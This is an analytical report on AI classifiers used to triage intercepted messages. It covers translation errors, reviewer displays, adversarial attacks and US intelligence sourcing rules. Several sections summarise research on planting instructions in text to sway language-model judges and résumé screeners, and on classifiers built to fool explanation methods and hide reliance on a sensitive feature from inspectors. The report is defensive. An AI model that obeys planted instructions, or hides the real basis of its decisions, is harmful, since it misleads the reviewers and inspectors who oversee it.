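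These people could read both languages, and a mark on a doubtful word showed them where to check. A reviewer who reads only English can do little with such a mark except ask someone else. Marking every doubtful word would also draw attention away from the evidence highlights. For triage, it seems better to mark doubt only where it affects the flag, for example with a dotted line under highlighted words that have a plausible alternative.

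### Two documented translation failures

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a photo he had posted of himself beside a bulldozer. The caption said "good morning" in Arabic, but Facebook automatically translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours and confirmed the mistake to Haaretz and to Magid (*Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, 2017).

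Magid reports that one letter separates the colloquial greeting from "hurt them". Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) suggested other explanations, including a rare dictionary sense of the same verb, "to attack by morning". Nobody outside Facebook seems to know which explanation is right. The bulldozer made the translation more believable because attackers had used such vehicles before. Separate pieces of evidence can seem to confirm each other even when one is a translation error.

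Human checking doesn't always catch such errors. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud service to transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance. An intelligence officer told them he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew.

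The longer version of the Associated Press investigation describes an error with an Arabic word that means both "payment" and the grip on a rocket launcher's tube. The machine translation used the wrong meaning, and the person verifying it did not notice at first. The officer, who was there by chance, caught the error. He said it could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists.

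The military told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated call used to identify a target. In this case a reviewer checked the translation but missed the error. The account comes from one anonymous officer, and the report does not identify the software that made the mistake. A reviewer who has just read "grip" may hear the Arabic word with that meaning in mind and so overlook the mistranslation. A linguist who translated the sentence before seeing the machine's version would be less likely to repeat its error.

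Training software on the right kind of speech may reduce such errors. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the army was training a language model on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. But officers quoted by Al-Quds (2025) said the military's Arabic chatbot sometimes failed to recognise modern slang, and one said colleagues who knew the dialects had to correct its work.

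### What the reviewer needs on screen

For the French call, a useful display would contain at least the following:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Translation, with highlight | "The pumps ship Friday. **Change the papers.**" |
| Original, with the matching words marked | "Les pompes partent vendredi. **Change les papiers.**" |
| Audio | The highlighted words, with a few seconds before and after |
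| Alternative readings | "Don't change the papers"; "shoes" or "bombs" for "pumps" |
| Linguist | A button that sends the excerpt for checking |

Alternative readings matter most to a reviewer who can't understand the original. The software should show how each one would affect the flag, such as "If the caller said 'don't', the score would be 0.55." (This example assumes a classifier that ignores the highlighted phrase when it follows "don't".) The software can offer only readings that the recogniser and translation system considered, so the text may be wrong even when no alternatives are listed.

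The audio should be one click away. The Associated Press reported that Israeli officers needed an extra step to hear the original call or see a translated transcript, and people under pressure to work fast may skip that step. *Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021) points out that listening takes longer than reading because people can't skim a recording as easily as a page. A short excerpt around the highlight is a reasonable compromise for a first check, although a sentence that changes the meaning of the highlighted passage may come much later in the call.

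Linguists are scarce, so an agency may not be able to send them everything. If reviewers accepted 90% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones in the opening example, they would send linguists 2,808 calls. At two minutes per excerpt, that is about 94 hours of work, compared with 363 hours for all 10,890 flags. But linguists would not see the relevant calls that reviewers dismissed because of a bad translation, and the early MATERIAL results suggest there could be many. The random sample of dismissed items described earlier should therefore go to linguists, who should translate each call before they see the machine's version.

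## Can the people being monitored manipulate the flags and highlights?

The errors described so far are mostly accidents, but someone who expects surveillance may also cause errors on purpose. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, sort attacks partly by the attacker's goals and knowledge. The table does the same for four aims an adversary might have in triage:

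| Aim | Result if it works | What the adversary needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a flag | The pumps message scores below 0.80 | Roughly what the classifier treats as suspicious |
| Flood the reviewers | Thousands of harmless messages score above 0.80 | The same, though a cruder guess may be enough |
| Misdirect the highlight | A reviewer gets the pumps message with only harmless words marked | How both the classifier and the highlighting method work |
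| Get an innocent person flagged | A reviewer gets messages that seem to implicate someone else | What triggers a flag, and how the system connects messages with people |

The third aim makes sense for someone who can't avoid a flag, perhaps because the flag depends on metadata, and who hopes the reviewer will dismiss it. This aim is probably the hardest for an outsider to achieve.

Secrecy makes all four harder, mainly because the adversary can't normally see which messages the system flagged. But an exporter can guess without a leak that an agency looks for talk of false papers, and secret classifiers often share weaknesses with public ones because they learn from similar text. Arrests, trials and leaks also reveal more over time. In legal review, a party may have to disclose its instructions to the software, as in the Cerebras case, though people have usually written the documents by then.

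### Flooding with keywords

Two public protests tried to flood the NSA's systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Protesters Give Cyber-Spies an E-Earful*, the organisers of Jam Echelon Day in October 1999 urged people to send millions of emails containing subversive-sounding words. They hoped to overload Echelon, a surveillance network that the NSA was said to coordinate. In 2013 the artist Ben Grosser released *ScareMail*, a browser extension that added a computer-generated nonsense story full of likely search terms to each email. Grosser's aim was to make searches return too many results to be useful.

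Nobody outside the agencies seems to know whether either protest had any effect. In 1999 the NSA declined to comment, and nobody could count the emails. The Los Angeles Times reported that even supporters expected little, because the agency was used to screening out noise. A news article in the Federation of American Scientists' *October 1999 News* (1999) predicted that the impact "probably will never be made public". According to The Daily Illini's *Browser add on hopes to disrupt NSA email filter* (2013), Grosser had to guess the search terms from a Homeland Security list for monitoring social media, and he called the intended results speculative.

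Suppose protesters flood the system in the opening example with 50,000 harmless messages and the classifier flags them all. Precision falls from 8.3% to 1.5%, and the reading time rises from 181 hours to 1,015. If the reviewers have time for only 10,890 messages and can't tell which ones protesters added, they will see about 161 of the 900 relevant messages the system found.

A flood does much less harm if software can recognise it. Removing 95% of the added messages would bring the reading time back to 223 hours. But discarding every message with protest text would also discard any that discussed a real plot. A safer filter would remove only the added text and score the rest of the message. ScareMail made this harder by generating a different story each time.

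The best-documented flood came from spam, not a protest. In September 2011 an unknown hacker took over the Yahoo account of an Iranian surveillance target and sent spam to its contacts, some of which were groups with thousands of members. The NSA's leaked slides, *Content Acquisition Optimization*, describe how collection rose sharply as the system gathered the spam, then gathered recipients' inboxes each time they viewed them. After nine days the agency stopped collecting the address books of the target and several contacts as an emergency measure, according to The Day's *NSA collects email address books*, a reprint of a Washington Post report. The spam therefore reduced the agency's coverage of a real target.

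According to an estimate in the slides, storing only address books and inboxes that belonged to targets would have cut the volume in one database by more than 90%. The episode also shows how someone could achieve the fourth aim, since receiving an email was enough to get a stranger's inbox collected. A triage display should therefore show who wrote the highlighted words, and whether the person under suspicion sent them, received them or only appeared in a contact list.

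### How easily do scores change?

Small changes in wording still cause some classifiers to make mistakes. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, a 2025 study of Polish text models, reports attack success rates of 3% to 18% against one small classifier, depending on the dataset. By contrast, *JevAdvBench* (2026) found that synonyms and similar edits barely affected Jev, a recent decision model, so the study examined what else an adversary who writes the input could do.

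Language models have a different weakness, because text inside a document can influence how they judge it. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, planted text in passages and asked two models how relevant each passage was to a search query. These are the false-positive rates for text planted in English:

| Planted text | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
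|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 26% |
| Words from the query | 27% | 38% |
| An instruction to the model | 69% | 54% |
| The same instruction, after a cleaning filter | 25% | 30% |
| Irrelevant but natural-looking content, after the filter | 24% | 35% |

The filter, which uses a language model to find and remove planted text, worked well against planted instructions but less well against ordinary-looking content. Planting text in other languages also raised the rates in most cases.

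A model's explanation may not reveal that planted text affected its score. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that instructions hidden in scientific papers modestly raised a language model's ratings but hardly changed the text of its reviews. Averages can also hide large effects. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), one reviewing system had the smallest average change in score, but the change varied widely between papers. Another system seemed stable, probably because it gave nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6.

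These experiments with language models tested ways to raise a score, which is what someone flooding reviewers or framing an innocent person wants. A smuggler wants to lower it, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many smugglers would avoid being flagged.

### How easily do highlights change?

A highlight can change even when the label doesn't. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made random edits to texts and used leave-one-out removal to find the most important word before and after. When the label stayed the same, the top word changed about 47% of the time for two older classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and 7.5% to 13% of the time for four language models. Some of this is unavoidable, because an edit may delete the top word. Replacing words with synonyms changed the top word at most about 3% of the time. An adversary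 who chose the edits deliberately, rather than at random, could presumably change the top word more often.

Highlights on recordings have a similar weakness. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) made inaudible changes to recordings that distorted deepfake detectors' heatmaps without changing their verdicts. As described earlier, Jain and Wallace produced a comparable effect on text by altering the classifier's attention weights rather than its input.

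Someone who controls the classifier can do much more. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) recreated credit-scoring and criminal-justice models designed to rely on a sensitive feature while making another feature look responsible. The deception works because LIME and Shapley values test altered inputs that look unlike real data, and the model can behave differently on those inputs. In nine of ten experiments, LIME or Shapley values ranked the sensitive feature first in at most 5% of the explanations. The paper's own method resisted this deception.

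The people under surveillance could rarely do this, but a vendor could, and so could an agency that wanted to hide its use of nationality from an inspector. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that detection methods exist but can't eliminate such deception in general. An inspector should therefore also replace the suspected feature in realistic messages and check whether the flags change, without relying on the vendor's highlights.

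### Cleaning the text and training on altered examples

The simplest defence is text normalisation, which converts variant characters and spellings to a standard form before classification. Software can also check a file for text that a reader would not see on the page. These steps counter many superficial changes, but they don't help when a message uses different words. Normalisation can also destroy evidence, since an odd spelling may be a name, a dialect word or a sign that the writer has something to hide. The agency should keep the original and place the highlight on it, so that the reviewer sees what the sender wrote.

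Adversarial training adds manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) used it on the text component of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and improved accuracy on manipulated text. The study left out changes to whole words, because these often change a sentence's meaning, and the largest models, because they needed too much computing power. In triage, adversarial training would likewise protect best against the kinds of change the agency had anticipated. Someone would also have to check that each altered message's label was still correct.

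### What can a certificate guarantee?

Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label. One method classifies many random selections of a message's words and takes a majority vote. Suppose each selection keeps 20 words of a 100-word message, and 90% of the selections vote for a flag. An adversary would have to change 40% of the votes to cancel it. The words an adversary replaces can affect only the selections that contain them:

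| Words replaced | Selections affected | Could this cancel the flag? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | No |
| 2 | 36% | No |
| 3 | 49% | Possibly |

Apart from a small allowance for sampling error, replacing any two words will not change the flag, even with replacements nobody has thought of. But an adversary can rewrite the whole message. The method also works poorly on short messages. Keeping 20% of the 11-word pumps message leaves two words, and only one in 55 possible selections contains both "change" and "papers". Finally, the proof guarantees only that the label will stay the same, so it also protects wrong labels.

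*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) extends the method to highlights. It scores each word by how often the selections containing it voted for the final label. An adversary can change votes only in selections that contain altered words, which tends to raise those words' scores. Wang and Jia use this to prove that if an adversary reverses the label by changing a limited number of words, at least a certain number of those words must appear among the top highlights. The guarantee weakens as the adversary changes more words.

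In one test on film reviews, the five top-ranked words included 89% of the planted words that had caused an error, compared with 49% for Shapley values. Computing the highlights added less than half a second, but the vote used 1,000 runs of the classifier per text, so a million messages would need a billion runs. The highlights would also help mainly with false flags, not evasion.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) proposes a guarantee that is easier to certify, called "soft" stability. A highlight has soft stability if adding a small random set of other words to it rarely changes the prediction, whereas "hard" stability requires that no small set of added words ever changes it. Soft stability therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction will hold when an adversary chooses the words.

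### Comparing independent models

Models are vulnerable to different kinds of manipulation, so comparing results from two models can expose some of it. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten equally qualified candidates. Planting one sentence of praise in a résumé raised it by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. Planting an instruction raised it by 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. An agency that compared both models' rankings would often have seen a suspicious difference when praise was planted, but less often when an instruction was.

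The benefit disappeared when about 80% or more of the candidates planted text, because they were competing for the same places. This competition offers little protection against flooding, because someone who wants to waste reviewers' time doesn't care which harmless message ranks first, and a system with a fixed threshold can flag them all.

Suppose an agency runs two classifiers with the error rates from the opening example and flags a message if either one does. If their errors are independent, they find 990 of the 1,000 relevant messages instead of 900, but they produce 19,880 false flags, and reading time rises from 181 hours to 348. If the second classifier learned from the same labelled messages, its errors won't be independent, and the agency may do much of the extra reading for little benefit.

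A single model's confidence is a poor substitute for a second opinion. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that four small language models were nearly as confident when they wrongly called a passage relevant as when they were right. Some systems refer low-confidence decisions to people, but *JevAdvBench* points out that researchers usually test these systems only on ordinary inputs. They give little protection if a manipulated message gets a confident wrong answer.

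Good average performance doesn't show that a model resists manipulation either. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* that GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as well as people agree with each other. But with one simple prompt, it labelled about 26% of random nonsense passages "perfectly relevant" when they contained the query. GPT-4o was much more resistant. An agency should test resistance to manipulation separately whenever it changes its model or instructions.

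### Treating the message as untrusted

Planted instructions work because a language model receives the agency's criteria and the sender's message as one stream of text. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that developers may never fully prevent this. Lists of forbidden phrases are weak because senders can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Marking the untrusted text and training models to ignore instructions inside it reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

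The post therefore recommends that a model processing text from an outsider have no more privileges than that outsider. A triage model should be able to return a label and a quotation, but not delete messages, search other files or add someone to a watch list. Ordinary software can then reject any output that doesn't have the expected form, and the agency can log every input and output to look for repeated attempts at manipulation.

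These limits don't fully solve the problem in triage, because a model that can only label messages can still keep one from every reviewer by labeling it irrelevant. An agency could send any message that seems to contain instructions to a person, but then anyone could flood the reviewers by adding instructions to harmless messages. It could instead remove the instructions automatically, but Vo and colleagues found that their filter sometimes deleted genuine text when nobody had planted anything. The agency should therefore score the message both with and without the removed text, and show the reviewer the original.

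### Finding what got through

Reading a random sample of unflagged messages, as in an elusion test, can reveal widespread evasion but will rarely reveal a single careful group. If 50 evasive messages are hidden among the 989,110 unflagged ones, a sample of 2,400 has an 11% chance of including any of them. Sampling more heavily from people with a confirmed flag would improve the chance of finding such messages. It would also expose more of those people's private messages, and would still miss groups the agency knows nothing about.

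Watching for drift means tracking how the messages and flags change over time. A crude flood should be obvious, because the number of flags jumps and the same words dominate the highlights. Evasion is harder to see. If the million messages in the example arrived over a year, reviewers who recognised every relevant one would confirm about 17 flags a week, but chance alone could produce anything from about 9 to 25, so a week with one-third fewer than usual would look ordinary. Even a clear change may have an innocent cause, such as a new export rule that prompts shipping clerks to write about licences.

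Drift is more dangerous when a system learns from reviewers' decisions. During a flood, reviewers correctly dismiss thousands of messages containing suspicious words, and the classifier may learn that those words are harmless. Later messages containing them could then go unflagged. The agency can reduce this risk by keeping suspected flood messages out of the training data and by comparing each new version of the classifier with an older one on a fixed set of messages.

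### What a highlight teaches an adversary

A faithful highlight shows anyone who obtains it what the system looks for. In the study of Polish models, altering words with high attribution scores caused significantly more errors than altering random words. An adversary would learn little about a complicated model from one leaked highlight, but thousands would show which words and metadata the model relies on. A plausible but unfaithful highlight would be less useful to an adversary, but it would also mislead the reviewer.

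The two kinds of highlight suggested earlier need different levels of protection. Marks on text that matches the agency's criteria, such as an instruction to falsify papers, reveal little that a smuggler couldn't guess. Attribution scores reveal more, especially those for metadata, such as the 1.5 that the sender's domain adds to the pumps message's score. An agency could show the marks to everyone, limit and log access to the attribution scores, and leave those scores out of reports it sends elsewhere. However, it should let inspectors see them, because inspectors may need them to find out that the classifier relies on something it shouldn't.

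## What may an analyst conclude from a highlight, and what must be recorded?

Suppose the display marks "Change the papers" in the pumps message. The analyst can conclude that someone using the sender's account wrote those words, because they are in the message. This would be true even if the software had picked the words at random. What the words show about export-control evasion depends on their context, who wrote them, and what that person knew about the shipment.

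The analyst may also conclude that the highlighted words helped cause the flag, but only if the highlight is faithful. Even then, the highlight only shows what the classifier learned from its training examples. It adds no evidence about the sender's intentions beyond what is in the message.

| Conclusion | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Someone using this account wrote "Change the papers" | The original message |
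| The sender wants to disguise industrial pumps | The rest of the message, facts about the sender, and other evidence such as the order |
| The phrase raised the classifier's score | A faithful highlight |
| Flags like this one are usually right | The results of earlier reviews |

### Counting the same evidence twice

If the software flagged the message because it contains an instruction to change the papers, the flag and the instruction are only one ground for suspicion, though an analyst might count them as two.

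The mistake can be large. In the opening example, 90% of relevant messages and 1% of irrelevant ones get a flag, so a flag is 90 times as common among relevant messages. Suppose that an instruction to change shipping papers is also 90 times as common among relevant messages, appearing in 45% of them and in 0.5% of irrelevant ones. An analyst who treats the two signs as independent starts from odds of 1 to 999, multiplies by 90 twice, and concludes that the message has an 89% chance of being relevant.

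Now suppose the classifier flags every message that contains such an instruction. Of the flagged messages with the instruction, 450 are relevant and 4,995 are irrelevant, so the chance that one of them is relevant is 8.3%. This is the same as for any other flagged message, because the flag already reflected the instruction.

But the correct figure would be 89% if the classifier had flagged messages for an unrelated reason, such as the mail server. About 405 of the 900 true flags would then contain the instruction, and so would about 50 of the 9,990 false ones. The message and the highlighted words could be identical in both cases. An analyst who doesn't know what the classifier used therefore can't tell how much evidence the passage adds to the flag, which is probably the best practical reason to care about faithfulness.

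Most real flags fall in between. The pumps flag depended partly on the phrase and partly on the sender's domain. An agency can allow for the overlap by counting how often a type of passage appears in the true and false flags its analysts have reviewed. If half of the true flags and a tenth of the false ones contained an instruction to change papers, a flagged message containing such an instruction would have a 31% chance of being relevant. An analyst without such figures can treat the flag only as a reason to read the message, and base any conclusion on the message and other evidence.

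Metadata can cause double counting that is harder to notice. A classifier may give weight to a sender's domain because an analyst's colleagues accepted earlier flags on messages from that domain. The score then partly reflects the colleagues' suspicions, so an analyst who cites it in support of their reports counts the same suspicions twice.

### What the American rules ask of analysts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common rules for American intelligence agencies, mostly in Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). Three directives and a more detailed standard are relevant to highlights, although none was written for triage displays.

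ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, covers analytic products such as reports and assessments. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, consider alternative explanations and acknowledge significant contrary information. They must also separate underlying intelligence from assumptions and judgments. For the pumps message, the separation might look like this:

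| Type of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Underlying intelligence | The sender wrote, "Change the papers to say farm equipment." |
| Assumption | "The papers" are customs documents for the pumps. |
| Judgment | The sender is probably disguising industrial pumps. |
| Alternative | A clerk is correcting a form that misdescribed irrigation pumps. |
| Description of method | A classifier selected the message with a score of 0.90. |

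The score belongs in the last row. An analyst who moved it into the judgment could make a serious error, because ICD 203 defines "very likely" as 80% to 95% and "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%. Someone who read the score of 0.90 as a probability would write that evasion was very likely. But an average flagged message in the opening example has an 8.3% chance of being relevant, so the correct term is "very unlikely".

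ODNI also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgment, and forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts may confuse the two if a display labels the classifier's score "confidence."

ODNI's ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite any source a judgment depends on, with an identifier that lets readers find it. They should cite the most original source suitable for analysis. For a highlighted passage, that would normally be the intercept, not the tool's summary of it. Citing the intercept also helps readers notice when two reports that seem to confirm each other rely on the same message.

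When an analyst cites a source that changes or that no system stores, such as a chat transcript, ODNI requires the agency to keep a record of it for at least a year. The requirement would seem to apply to a highlight that software computes on request and then discards, if an analyst cites it.

ICS 206-01, which ODNI signed in December 2024, is the standard that deals most directly with classifiers. Federal News Network reported that it covers public and commercial information and explains how to cite classification models and generative AI. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, ODNI adviser Chris Rasmussen said analysts could cite a machine's inferences, judgments or scores, and how it determined them. According to Pangea Research, the standard treats AI tools as sources, so readers need details such as a model's accuracy and the threshold applied.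 A checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* adds the model version, the origin of the training data, and precision and recall.

Precision depends on the base rate, so the citation should also name the collection used to measure it. Intercepts are neither public nor commercial information, so the standard does not seem to cover the pumps message, but an agency could use the same form of citation.

The most recent of the directives, ODNI's ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes staff responsible for conclusions they reach with AI and requires that they be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings. Agencies must make their AI systems auditable, list their models in a registry, and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. They must also normally tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive.

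### The directives do not require faithful highlights

ICDs 203, 206 and 505 contain no test of whether a highlight reflects what the model used, and the published accounts of ICS 206-01 mention none. A display could meet the traceability requirement by linking each highlighted passage to the original message, even if the model did not use that passage.

The right to challenge a finding arguably implies a right to know its real basis. An analyst who sees only "Change the papers" highlighted can challenge the interpretation of that phrase, but has no reason to question the 1.5 points from the sender's domain. This is a sensible reading of ICD 505's purpose, but an agency could equally argue that an analyst who can read the message and dismiss the flag already has everything the directive requires.

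Congress has come somewhat closer to requiring a test. The law already required the Director of National Intelligence to specify how agencies should audit models and what documents auditors should get, as GovInfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* shows. A December 2025 amendment, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires testing standards proportionate to risk, with benchmarks for qualities that include transparency. Deletion tests and planted causes, described earlier, would fit under transparency. But the law does not mention explanations or highlights, and its example uses are machine translation and recognising objects in images.

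### Are the rules still in force?

ODNI's own list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included all three directives and the open-source standard in April 2026, with a notice that policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". In July, the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* also listed all four and marked none as rescinded, although it marks several other documents as rescinded. ICDs 203 and 206 and the open-source standard were therefore apparently in force in July. The July list is too early to show whether the review had changed any of them by December 2026.

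ICD 505's status is less certain. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded an earlier memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". ICD 505 relies on NSM-25 for its impact assessments and minimum risk practices, so those provisions now refer to a rescinded document. But ODNI issued ICD 505 under several laws and an executive order, not under NSM-25, and the provisions on traceability and on rejecting AI findings do not refer to NSM-25. NSPM-11 therefore probably left those two provisions in force, although ODNI may have replaced them since.

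The White House also told agencies to update their policies once new guidance was out. It set deadlines of September 3 for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and October 3 for officials to submit standard testing methods for review. Both dates had passed by December 2026. The testing methods should obviously include a test of highlights, but the memorandum allows officials to classify the methods, so the public might not learn whether they do.

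### A record another analyst could check

Since the rules leave the details open, an agency has to decide what to save when its software flags a message. The record should let a second analyst check both the evidence in the message and the reason for the flag. For the pumps message, it might contain the following, with an invented version number and decision:

| Field | Entry | What a second analyst can check |
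|---|---|---|
| Item | Identifier and time of collection | Whether another report used the same message |
| Original text | Both sentences as sent, with any transcript or translation | Whether the highlight omits or distorts something |
| Model | Export-control classifier, version 7 | Whether the same version gives the same result |
| Score and threshold | 0.90, threshold 0.80 | How close the message came to having no flag |
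| Highlight and method | "Change the papers" and "pumps", by leave-one-out removal | Whether the score falls to 0.45 and 0.75 without them |
| Metadata used | Sender's domain; score without it, 0.67 | Whether the flag depended on something outside the text |
| Reviewer's decision | Accepted after reading the whole message; a corrected form remains possible | Whether the reasons justify the decision |

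For a language model, the record must also include the instructions, the settings and the complete response, because the model may give a different response the next time.

The second analyst can repeat the calculations only if the agency keeps the old model, which may be impossible when a vendor runs the model and replaces it without notice. The White House memorandum should help, since it tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency should still save the results of the main deletion tests when the software makes the flag, so that the second analyst at least has the figures, even if they can't be verified without the model.

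### Is this too much for first-pass triage?

People doing triage could reasonably object to this much paperwork. If reviewers spent two minutes filling in each flag's record by hand, the 10,890 flags in the opening example would require 363 hours, twice the time needed to read them. More than nine in ten of those records would concern irrelevant messages. The rules also support the objection, because ICDs 203 and 206 apply to analytic products, and a decision to pass a message to a colleague is not one. Even for a finished product, ODNI lets an agency in a crisis publish first and add missing sources within 30 days.

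Having software fill in the record removes most of the burden. The software already has every entry in the table except the reviewer's decision, and the reviewer has to accept or dismiss the flag anyway. At two kilobytes each, the records for all 10,890 flags would total about 22 megabytes. The highlights and deletion tests may take a lot of computing time with a slow method, but the agency already does much of that computation if it displays highlights.

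Written reasons take reviewers' time, so the agency could ask for them whenever someone accepts a flag but for only a random 5% of dismissals. At the acceptance rates in the earlier translation example, reviewers would write 2,808 reasons for accepted flags, which would take about 23 hours at 30 seconds each. If the agency asked for reasons only for these, dismissing a flag would be less work than accepting one, and a tired reviewer might start dismissing doubtful messages. Including the sample of dismissals would weaken that incentive and add only about three hours. With both kinds of reasons, reviewing would take about 15% longer, which seems acceptable if accepting a flag can lead to surveillance of the sender.

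Full citations can wait until someone uses the message in a report. According to Pangea Research, ICS 206-01 is similar: it calls for detailed sourcing in finished assessments, less in curated reports, and only good metadata for internal research holdings.

Privacy is a stronger objection than workload to keeping a complete record of every flag, because the record would include copies of 9,990 irrelevant messages, many of them private and some perhaps due for deletion. For dismissed flags, the agency could instead store the message's identifier and a hash, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if the text did. The message would stay in the original collection, subject to its deletion date. Once it is deleted, nobody can check whether the reviewer was right to dismiss it, so any sampling of dismissed flags has to happen before then.
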